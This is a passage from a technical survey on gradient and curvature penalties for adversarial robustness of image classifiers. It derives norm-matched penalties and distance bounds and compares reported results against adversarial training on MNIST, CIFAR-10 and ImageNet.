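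The loss-gradient penalty used in double backpropagation also differs from the penalty that small noise produces. With two classes, where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct class and z is the difference between the logits, double backpropagation multiplies ‖∇z‖² by (1 − q)², whereas noise multiplies it by q(1 − q). At q = 0.99 these weights are 0.0001 and 0.0099, and at q = 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.0099. Double backpropagation therefore weights mistakes most heavily, including confident ones. If the labels occurred exactly as often as the network predicted, averaging (1 − q)² over the labels would give q(1 − q).

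Varga and colleagues compared the clean accuracy of networks trained with each penalty on 2,000 images, averaged over ten runs. On MNIST, networks reached 97.89% with the loss gradient, 97.79% with an estimate of the logit Jacobian and 97.39% with neither. On CIFAR-10 the logit Jacobian did better, reaching 59.24% against 57.45% for the loss gradient and 55.63% for the baseline. They suggest this is because the loss gradient vanishes as the network fits its training data, which makes the right penalty weight harder to find. Penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities, as Sokolić and colleagues had done in 2017, was slightly worse on MNIST than using the logits.

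### The norm that matches the attack

An attacker's budget limits the size of the change δ, which can be measured in several norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute coordinate. In general, the ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coordinates.

To first order, the change raises the loss by ∇L·δ. Hölder's inequality limits this product to

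∇L·δ ≤ ‖∇L‖∗ ‖δ‖,

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓp norm and ‖∇L‖∗ is its dual, the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For every gradient there is some δ that reaches the limit, so the worst loss within a budget ε is approximately

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖∗.

The appropriate penalty against an ℓ∞ attack is therefore an ℓ1 penalty. The last column of the table gives the estimated rise in the loss for the two-pixel example, where the loss gradient is (−0.73, −0.18) and ε = 0.1.

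| Attacker's limit | Best small change | Matching penalty | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (each coordinate) | Move every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss | ℓ1 norm | 0.091 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean length) | Move along the gradient | ℓ2 norm | 0.075 |
| ℓ1 (total change) | Move only the coordinate with the largest derivative | ℓ∞ norm | 0.073 |

The differences are small with two pixels but can be very large in high dimension. If all d coordinates of a gradient have the same size, its ℓ1 norm is √d times its ℓ2 norm, or 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, in ReLU networks with standard random initial weights, the ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient does not depend on d. Its ℓ1 norm therefore grows as √d, so an attack with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel does more damage at higher resolution. They found the same growth after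 ordinary training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but not after strong adversarial training.

The estimate also links gradient penalties to adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that averaging the losses on the clean and attacked inputs gives, to first order, L + (ε/2)‖∇L‖∗. Training with the one-step ℓ∞ attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, therefore corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient.

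The term (ε/2)‖∇L‖∗ contains the norm, whereas a Tikhonov penalty contains its square. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, obtain the square by replacing the fixed limit on the attack's size with a term that grows with that size. Subtracting ‖δ‖²/(2τ), for some constant τ, from the increase in loss caused by an attack δ gives a largest net increase of (τ/2)‖∇L‖∗² to first order. Squaring makes the penalty act mostly on the examples with the steepest loss and hardly at all on those with small gradients.

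Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalties on the loss gradient, and found that the match between norms mattered less than the theory suggests. The results were almost identical after adjusting for scale, because the gradient's two norms were nearly proportional across all the networks. This is expected when the gradient is spread over many coordinates of similar typical size. A gradient concentrated on a few pixels would have a much smaller ℓ1 norm for the same ℓ2 norm, so the result may not hold for data where a few inputs carry most of the information.

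### A lower bound on the distance to the boundary

A rise in the loss does not always change the prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko bound the distance to the boundary itself. Suppose the network classifies x correctly, so that every mⱼ(x) is positive. For any radius R, the prediction stays the same for every change no larger than

min { R, minⱼ mⱼ(x) / max ‖∇mⱼ(y)‖∗ },

where the maximum runs over all points y within R of x.

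The proof follows the straight line from x to the altered input. Along this line, mⱼ can fall by at most the line's length times the largest gradient norm on it. The prediction changes only if some mⱼ falls to zero, which requires a line of length at least mⱼ(x) divided by that norm. The limit R is necessary because the maximum covers only points within distance R of x. A larger R extends the region but may include steeper gradients, so one takes the R that gives the best guarantee.

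For a linear classifier, the bound is exact. In the two-pixel example, it gives the Euclidean distance of 0.36 already calculated. It also gives an ℓ∞ distance equal to the margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient, which is 1.5/5 = 0.3.

Hein and Andriushchenko restrict the maximum to a neighbourhood because an ideal classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. A bound based on the steepest slope anywhere would reflect only the sharp transitions, so it would be poor even for inputs far from them. In their experiments, local estimates of the largest gradient were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They computed local estimates for kernel methods and for networks with one smooth hidden layer, and note that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

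The cross-Lipschitz penalty simplifies the bound by using the gradient differences only at the training input, rather than the largest ones nearby, and by relying on the cross-entropy loss to enlarge the margin.

The direction of the gradient matters too, as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* shows for networks that are linear around each input. Near x, such a network computes Jx + b, so each mⱼ has the form wⱼ·x + βⱼ and the distance to its boundary is (wⱼ·x + βⱼ)/‖wⱼ‖. If βⱼ/‖wⱼ‖ is bounded above, this distance is greatest when wⱼ points in the same direction as x. This result assumes the linear formula holds everywhere, so the real distance can be shorter if the formula changes before the boundary.

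### Lowering the penalty by rescaling the logits

The bound depends on the ratio of margin to gradient. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number s changes the penalties but not this ratio or the boundary. For example, if a two-class linear classifier has a margin of 5 at some input and the margin's gradient has length 1, the ratio is 5 for every s.

| Scale s | Margin | Squared gradient of the margin | Length of the loss gradient | Cross-entropy loss | Distance to the boundary |
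|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.0625 | 0.056 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 |

Shrinking the logits by a factor of four cuts a penalty on the logit Jacobian, or on class differences, by a factor of 16, but it raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.0067 to 0.25. The balance between the penalty and the loss determines the scale of the logits. The penalty is therefore informative only alongside the margin. If the loss effectively fixes the margin, a smaller gradient does mean a longer distance to the decision boundary, which is how the same penalty increases that distance for linear models.

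Hoffman and colleagues report that their penalty cut the average Jacobian norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1 while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. They infer that the boundaries moved away from the data. Dividing all the logits by 30 would have given the same two results without moving the boundaries, so the inference also depends on the attacks and pictures of decision regions that they present.

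As with the noise penalty for cross-entropy, a network can lower the loss-gradient penalty on correctly classified examples by enlarging its logits, which makes its predictions more confident. The length of the loss gradient is s/(1 + e⁵ˢ), which is 8 × 10⁻⁹ at s = 4. On misclassified examples, enlarging the logits raises the penalty, since the loss gradient grows roughly in proportion to s.

A tiny loss gradient also hampers attacks that rely on it, which is a common form of gradient masking. Once the margin exceeds about 104, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability of the other class to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, although the decision boundary has not moved. An attacker can avoid this by following the gradient of the margin, whose direction does not depend on s.

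Finlay and Oberman use the same ratio to explain why defensive distillation failed. This method, introduced by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, trains a network with a softmax temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. A high temperature shrinks the gradients of the probabilities, but it also pushes the probabilities towards equality, which removes the gap that an attacker has to close. As the temperature approaches zero, the gap stays wide but the steepest gradient grows without limit. A footnote in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, by Hoffman and colleagues, reports that a network trained with this method seemed robust to attacks computed at one temperature but proved fragile to attacks computed at another.

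### Gradients near a training point

Even with the scale fixed, a small gradient at a training input does not limit the gradient a short distance away. Suppose the margin is 1 at x = 0, stays constant up to x = 0.01, and then falls at a rate of 100, reaching zero at x = 0.02. Every first-derivative penalty at x = 0 is zero, whichever function and norm the developer chooses. The bound of Hein and Andriushchenko accounts for the steep slope and guarantees robustness only up to a distance of 0.01.

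A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a zero Jacobian at an input makes the network constant only within the linear region around that input. The distance to the decision boundary then depends on where that region ends and how the network behaves beyond it.

Finlay and Oberman make the missing condition explicit. For a loss ℓ whose value shows whether the prediction is correct, such as minus the margin, they define ω(ε) as the most by which ℓ can exceed its linear approximation after a change of size ε. Let ℓ₀ be the value at which the prediction becomes wrong. An input is safe up to a distance ε if

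(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ ≥ ε.

A network therefore needs a wide gap, a small gradient and a small ω(ε). Minimising the usual loss widens the gap, and the penalty reduces the gradient, but neither directly controls ω. In practice ω can only be estimated from samples, so the resulting certificates are approximate.

Varga and colleagues base their finding that training does not exploit this freedom partly on a five-layer network fitted to 100 noisy samples of sin(5x). Raising the penalty weight flattened the whole curve, including between the samples. To check that the network could fit a step-like solution, they added a copy of every sample, shifted by 0.001 and with the same target, and the network fitted those too. The smooth solution therefore came from the training process, not from a lack of capacity, at least for a function of one variable.

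Measurements on images are less reassuring. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 256 × 256 pixels and found that the loss gradient at a test image was only about half as large as the average gradient on the way to its attacked version. They suggest that this may explain why training on multi-step attacks works better than training on one-step attacks. Without strong adversarial training, the gradients also kept shrinking on the training images while growing on the test images. Some of that gap probably arises because the loss gradient shrinks on examples the network fits confidently and stays large on test images it gets wrong.

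### Curvature penalties

Curvature measures how fast the gradient itself changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, work out its effect for two classes by approximating the loss near x with a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in the loss that would cause a mistake, G the Euclidean length of the loss gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian in input space, assumed positive. The distance to the boundary is then at least

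(G/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1).

With c = 1 and G = 1, the bound is close to 1 when the curvature is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.2 when ν = 40. As G goes to zero, the bound approaches √(2c/ν), which is 0.22 for ν = 40. At that curvature, a gradient penalty alone could raise the guaranteed distance only from 0.2 to 0.22, even if it removed the gradient entirely. Removing the curvature while keeping G = 1 would raise it to 1.

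The lower bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.43 between the two directions in an ordinary network (1 would be perfect), compared with about 0.02 for random vectors. After a period of adversarial training, the alignment was 0.90 and the curvature had fallen sharply. The flatter loss also narrowed the gap in accuracy between weak and strong attacks. At a budget of 4/255 per pixel, the original network's accuracy was 38% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After the adversarial training, the figures were 61% and 57%.

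To test whether low curvature was itself a cause of robustness, they trained networks with a penalty on it, called CURE. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and a difference of two gradients approximates each product:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h.

Each product takes one extra backward pass. A few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, so CURE uses directions already known to have high curvature instead of random ones. The step h is deliberately large enough to cross a ReLU network's kinks, so that the penalty includes the change in slope that the exact Hessian misses. Networks trained this way approached the robustness of adversarially trained ones, and the gap was largest for the smaller of two architectures.

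A steep linear function has no curvature, so a curvature penalty does not replace a gradient penalty. The curvature penalty also has the same problem of scale. In the classifier with a margin of 5, multiplying the logits by four reduces the curvature of the loss at the training input from 0.0066 to 3 × 10⁻⁸. Measuring the curvature over a finite step helps only if the step reaches far enough for the loss to start rising.

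### Computing the penalties

Modern software performs the second backward pass of double backpropagation automatically, in a few lines of code.

In a ReLU network, the logit Jacobian stays constant as a bias changes, until a unit switches on or off and the Jacobian jumps. A penalty on the Jacobian therefore gives the biases no gradient, and it is a discontinuous function of the weights. Varga and colleagues, who point this out, saw no training problems that they could trace to it.

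Finlay and Oberman found double backpropagation too slow for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. Their program computes the gradient once, scales it to a unit vector v, treats v as fixed, and uses

‖∇L(x)‖² ≈ ((L(x + hv) − L(x)) / h)².

The method needs only two ordinary backward passes. For ℓ∞ attacks, v is the vector of signs of the gradient's coordinates, scaled by 1/√d, so the penalty is the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient divided by d. The method was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on those for CIFAR-10.

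The approximation error is useful. Because the step has a finite length, the difference also includes half of h times the curvature along v, so training tends to reduce upward curvature in the steepest direction. This effect is local, since the experiments used h = 0.01, while the average attack that fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network had a length of 0.12. Where the gradient is exactly zero, as in the example with the kink at 0.01, v is also zero and the approximate penalty is no better than the exact one.

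The Jacobian of the logits takes more work because it has one row per class. Computing it exactly requires a backward pass for each of the K classes, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Hoffman and colleagues instead draw a random unit vector u with K coordinates and differentiate the single number u·z, where z is the vector of logits. The coordinates of u are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1/K, so

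‖J‖² = K × average of ‖Jᵀu‖²,

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. (One of their printed formulas omits the factor K, but their algorithm includes it.)

In the two-pixel example, the true value is 11, but a single draw can give anything from 0.18 to 21.8. These errors largely cancel over a batch of examples. With batches of 100 on MNIST, one draw per example produced networks almost identical to those trained with the exact Jacobian. The same method works for the cross-Lipschitz penalty if the program subtracts the average of u's coordinates from each coordinate, which removes the part of the gradient that all classes share.

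| Method | Quantity | Training time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Finite difference (Finlay and Oberman) | Loss gradient | About 2.5 times on CIFAR-10, 1.6 to 1.7 times on ImageNet |
| Exact Jacobian | All logit gradients | Grows in proportion to the number of classes |
| One random projection (Hoffman and colleagues) | Estimate of the logit Jacobian's norm | About 1.3 times on MNIST, 2 times on CIFAR-10 |

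The figures come from different networks and graphics processors, so small differences between them mean little. For comparison, adversarial training with seven-step attacks took five to six times as long as ordinary training in Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments.

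## How much robustness gradient penalties have bought

### Results up to 2019

By 2019, gradient penalties had a poor reputation as a defence. Finlay and Oberman listed seven proposals, including Ross and Doshi-Velez's squared ℓ2 penalty. They called the evidence for these methods mixed and judged that none had competed with adversarial training with multi-step attacks.

Researchers also suspected gradient masking, because several defences that produced small gradients had failed against better attacks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) cites a survey of the defences presented at a single conference, most of which relied on masked gradients. Adversarial training has held up against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence.

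Finlay and Oberman therefore used four different attacks on 1,000 random test images and recorded the smallest successful change to each image. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Another, the Boundary attack, uses no gradients, so masking cannot stop it. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks for ReLU networks trained with a squared ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient.

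| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

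The penalty clearly made the networks more robust, but adversarial training at 2/255 gave higher accuracy than the stronger penalty in all three tests. Under attacks of 2/255, the difference is small enough to be sampling error. Under attacks of 8/255, the network adversarially trained for that budget leads the penalised one by 12.7 points. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%, which fits only the network trained at 2/255.

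The ImageNet experiment trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with a squared ℓ2 gradient penalty. It measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. The stronger penalty raised this accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2% under adversarial perturbations of size 2/255, but only from 1.1% to 4.1% at 8/255. Clean top-5 accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. Adversarial training on ImageNet would have taken too long, so there was no adversarially trained model to compare with.

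The penalty did better when Finlay and Oberman measured attacks by Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, the average length of the smallest successful attack was 0.81 with the stronger ℓ2 penalty and 0.74 after adversarial training at 8/255. This comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarial training used ℓ∞ attacks. The penalised network also had lower clean accuracy, 79.7% against 83.7%.

### An ℓ1 penalty on ImageNet

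Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) supplied the missing ImageNet comparison in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They first examined existing networks and found that the loss gradient was about 100 times smaller in the robust ones. For Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, the gradient's average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. In the adversarially trained network, the norm averaged 11 on images where a ten-step attack failed and 76 where it succeeded.

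To find out whether small gradients could produce robustness, they trained a Swin-B with the objective

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/s) ‖∇L‖₁,

where L is the cross-entropy loss, ε is 4/255, and s = 0.225 converts pixel brightness into the units of the network's input. The product (ε/s)‖∇L‖₁ is the first-order estimate of how much an ℓ∞ attack can raise the loss. Dividing the objective by 0.8 shows that it counts this rise 1.5 times, so to first order the network prepares for a budget of 6/255.

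The network started from an ordinary pretrained model and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) without adversarial examples. The competing network also started from a pretrained model and used a leading recipe for adversarial training, with three-step PGD attacks at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested both with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes gradient-based methods with different losses and a method that only queries the network's outputs.

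| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Network passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 | 2.94 |

The penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and took 63% as much time per batch. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by six or seven points. At 1/255, the gap in robust accuracy was only 0.4 points, although adversarial training for that smaller budget might have widened it. Under 100-step PGD attacks with larger budgets, the gap grew but stayed below ten points.

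How much time the penalty saves over adversarial training depends on the number of attack steps. Each step takes two passes, so single-step adversarial training needs about four in total, one fewer than the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that this single-step version collapsed during the long training run, while the penalty did not. At epoch 57, the single-step version's accuracy was 52% against the attack it had trained on, but 9.78% against 100-step PGD.

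They also fine-tuned the penalised network for 30 epochs at different weights to test how far a heavier penalty could close the gap. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 lowered the weight on the ordinary loss from 0.8 to 0.6, so the ratio between them rose from 1.5 to 2.3. Robust accuracy rose from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest value in the sweep, while clean accuracy fell from 77.78% to about 76.2%. At that setting, the penalised network was worse than the adversarially trained one on both measures.

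The method also came close to the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but against a weaker baseline. With PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the penalty gave 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for adversarial training. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists a network of the same design with 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy, both higher than the penalised network's. That network was trained with single-step adversarial training, the method that collapsed on the transformer.

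### Smooth activation functions

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the penalty's success to GeLU, the activation function in the Swin-B transformer. GeLU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below that input. It resembles ReLU, but its slope rises gradually from about 0 to about 1 as the input goes from −1 to 1.

To isolate the effect, they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, both smooth functions. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained each version for three epochs, including the one that kept its ReLUs. They then trained copies of each for 50 epochs, some with the penalty and others with adversarial training.

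| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty and one point with adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that the penalty is harder to optimise with ReLU. Training lowers the penalty by using derivatives that predict how the input gradient will respond to a small change in the weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, so a step that should lower the penalty according to these derivatives may raise it instead. With GeLU, the input gradient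 changes smoothly, so the derivatives predict the effect of a step more accurately.

The penalised ReLU network's low clean accuracy supports this explanation, because it shows that the network could not fit the ordinary task. Gradient masking would probably have made the attacks fail but left clean accuracy high.

Gradient penalties can work with ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman used a finite-step penalty on theirs, and Varga and colleagues trained small ones without trouble. The ReLU network in the 2024 test might have done better with settings chosen for it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks needed a low initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, to succeed at the required penalty strength. They suggest that unsuitable optimisers may have contributed to earlier disappointing results.

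### What separates the penalty from adversarial training

At the test images, the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 in both robust transformers, compared with 28.7 in the ordinary one. The two robust networks also had similar average curvature there. Larger gradients at the test images therefore do not explain the remaining gap. Between an image and its attacked version, however, the gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalised network. The penalty acts only at the training images, whereas adversarial training also lowers the loss some distance away from them.

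Applying the penalty at altered images helped a little. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with the penalty at images with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 4/255) raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. This small effect is unsurprising, because random noise is a poor substitute for an attack in high dimension. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty at attacked images gave 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training alone.

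The networks also differed on images they misclassified, where the adversarially trained network had mostly large gradients but the penalised one had many small ones. Small gradients on these images don't improve robust accuracy, because a misclassified image already counts as a failure without an attack.

The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In both robust transformers the gradient was largest along object edges, while in the ordinary one it was largest in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore trained a network to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edges in the image. This objective depends only on the gradient's direction, yet the network reached 35.02% robust accuracy, about 60% of the robust accuracy from adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 76.80%.

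The effect depended on which gradient was aligned and how. Aligning the loss gradient failed because training did not converge. Aligning the absolute values of the logit gradient produced a pattern that followed the edges but flipped sign from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust. Adversarial training also made many gradient entries in the green colour channel especially small, but doubling the penalty on that channel did not reproduce the benefit and slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

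### Work since 2024

The evidence that a gradient penalty can nearly match adversarial training on ImageNet comes from one group, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Adversarial training has also gained from larger networks and more data. In the 2024 comparison, an adversarially trained Swin-L, the larger version of the same transformer, reached 59.56% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the leading network in the May 2026 list by Croce and colleagues reached 73.71% at 8/255, and even a PreActResNet-18 reached 58.50% with 100 million additional synthetic images. Gradient penalties may benefit from the same resources, but the published comparisons do not test this.

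Johnson and Rim report a similar pattern with a different kind of local penalty. Their method looks at which units in a ReLU network are active to find the directions in which the network is sensitive, then penalises its response along them without computing input gradients. On MNIST it matched 40-step adversarial training for attacks of up to 1.2% of an image's Euclidean length, and three-step training for attacks of up to 2%, but fell behind for larger attacks. It required as much computation as 2.8 attack steps.

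*DREG*, from June 2026, penalises the Jacobian of each layer separately:

(1/L) Σₗ Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖²,

where L here is the number of layers, zᵢ is the input to unit i of layer l, φ′ is the slope of its activation function, and Wᵢ is its vector of incoming weights. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's Jacobian, so the program can compute the penalty during the forward pass. It cannot tell whether one layer's sensitive directions feed into those of the next, however, so it may penalise sensitivity that never reaches the output.

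The experiment consisted of 960 training runs of small fully connected networks, covering eight data sets, four activation functions, six methods and five random seeds. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.36% with a penalty on the loss gradient and 76.27% with no regularisation. DREG's advantage over these two was statistically significant, but its advantage over dropout (76.55%), which randomly disables units during training, was not. DREG used one fixed penalty weight throughout, so tuning might change the ranking.

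These figures do not measure adversarial robustness. The noisy version of MNIST had 40% of its training labels corrupted, and the noisy heart recordings had random Gaussian noise. The paper tests no adversarial attacks and warns against extending its conclusions to them.

Other recent work uses input smoothness to stabilise explanations of a network's predictions. A common explanation of an image classifier is a map of its input gradient, which marks the pixels that most affect the score. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how far a small, deliberately chosen change to the image could rotate this gradient, on a scale from 0 to about 2. They call one of their methods explicit curvature regularisation, but it penalises the squared norm of the loss gradient, as double backpropagation does.

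For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Imagenette, a small set of photographs, the penalty lowered average sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.11 and raised clean accuracy from 77% to 84%. Adversarial training gave a sensitivity of 0.21 and an accuracy of 78%. The penalty made training about four times as slow, whereas a large learning rate gave 0.10 and 83% without adding training time. This agrees with the correlation that Ma and Ying found between flat minima and small input gradients.

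Stable explanations do not imply stable predictions, though. The gradient of a two-class linear classifier has the same direction everywhere, so its explanation never rotates, even for inputs near the decision boundary. The gain in clean accuracy also contrasts with the six-point loss on ImageNet. The penalty strengths and training conditions were very different, and a mild penalty is more likely to help when training data are scarce.

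### What attacks can establish

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value for the images tested.

Using several kinds of attack reduces the risk of a misleading result. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications. Its leaderboard excludes defences that generally have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop during prediction, because these features often obstruct attacks without making the classifier much more robust.

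Even so, AutoAttack can miss vulnerabilities. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. An error of this size could affect either network in the ImageNet comparison, and it would matter there because the gap at 4/255 is 4.5 points.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several further checks for gradient masking on the penalised transformer:

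- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based methods increased its success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks increased it by 0.08 points.
- PGD attacks computed on the adversarially trained network left 63.59% accuracy when transferred to the penalised one, while attacks computed on the penalised network itself left 54%. If its gradients had been uninformative, the transferred attacks might have worked better.
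- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew, as it should when an attack has enough room to change the image.

On CIFAR-10, replacing a 50-step PGD attack with AutoAttack lowered the penalised network's accuracy by 7.1 points and the adversarially trained network's by 6.8, so the weaker attack overstated both networks' robustness by about the same amount. Together with the earlier checks, this makes severe gradient masking unlikely. An attack designed for gradient penalties could lower the penalised network's accuracy further, for example by searching for starting points farther from the image, where that network is steeper.

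Only a mathematical certificate can rule out every attack up to a given size, and useful certificates are hard to obtain for large networks. Finlay and Oberman's formula is only approximate in practice. For their strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network, it gave an upper bound of 55.3% on the error under perturbations of up to 8/255, but their attacks produced an error of 58.7%. A version based on the steepest gradient anywhere gave no useful ℓ∞ guarantee.

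Attacks and certificates measure robustness only to the kinds of changes they cover. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks from the ℓ∞ robustness list classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions that includes fog, but robustness to small pixel changes is a poor predictor of robustness to any particular corruption.

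## Why an equal penalty in every direction can flatten differences between classes

An isotropic penalty discourages changes in a classifier's scores both between classes and within each class. A strong enough penalty should therefore shrink both kinds of change, even though the classifier needs the changes between classes to tell them apart. Lin, Dukler and colleagues (2019) make this argument about both input noise and gradient penalties in *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization*. They warn that, at the strength needed to prevent attacks, these methods "tend to smear out the classifier in all directions" around the training examples and reduce test accuracy.

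Their own experiment did not show this drawback. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with an isotropic gradient penalty and tuned its strength. The error on clean test images fell from 16.29% to 15.61%, and the error under a 20-step attack at 8/255 fell from 90.15% to 40.06%. The error under attack was lower than any that Finlay and Oberman obtained at that attack size, even with adversarial training. All the attacks followed the gradient of the loss, so gradient masking may explain part of the improvement. The training error still reached zero, so the penalty had not prevented the network from separating its training classes. The strength at which a penalty would prevent this depends on how the classes are arranged and where training applies the penalty.

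### Two classes with a gap between them

Suppose the inputs lie on a line. Class A fills everything to the left of −g and has target −1, class B fills everything to the right of g and has target 1, and the gap of width 2g between them is empty. Consider the function f that minimises

∫(f − t)² dx + λ∫f′² dx,

where t is the target, the first integral covers the two classes and the second covers the whole line, including the gap. Li and colleagues note that when the examples are spread evenly over a region and λ = 1, the minimiser solves the differential equation f − Δf = t. Here the corresponding equations are f − λf″ = t inside the classes and f″ = 0 in the gap. The solution is a straight line across the gap, and inside each class it approaches the target exponentially over a distance of about √λ. Matching the values and slopes where the pieces meet gives the score at the edge of class B:

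f(g) = g/(g + √λ).

When √λ equals g, the score at the edge is half its target. When √λ is nine times g, the score is a tenth of its target, and the difference in output between the two class edges falls from 2 to 0.2. But the decision boundary stays at zero, so every input is still classified correctly and is as far from the boundary as before. The flattening therefore reduces neither accuracy nor robustness.

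This depends on the symmetry between the classes. Suppose that class A fills only a strip of width a beside the gap, with no examples beyond it. Class A then contributes less to the loss, and the boundary moves towards it by

(√λ/2)(coth(a/√λ) − 1),

as long as the boundary remains in the gap. The hyperbolic cotangent, coth, is close to 1 when a is several times √λ and grows rapidly as a becomes smaller than √λ. With g = a = 1, the boundary moves by 0.16 at λ = 1. At λ = 4, it lies inside class A and about 18% of the class is on the wrong side. Flattening therefore harms a narrow class before it harms a wide one.

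### Penalties that apply only at the training examples

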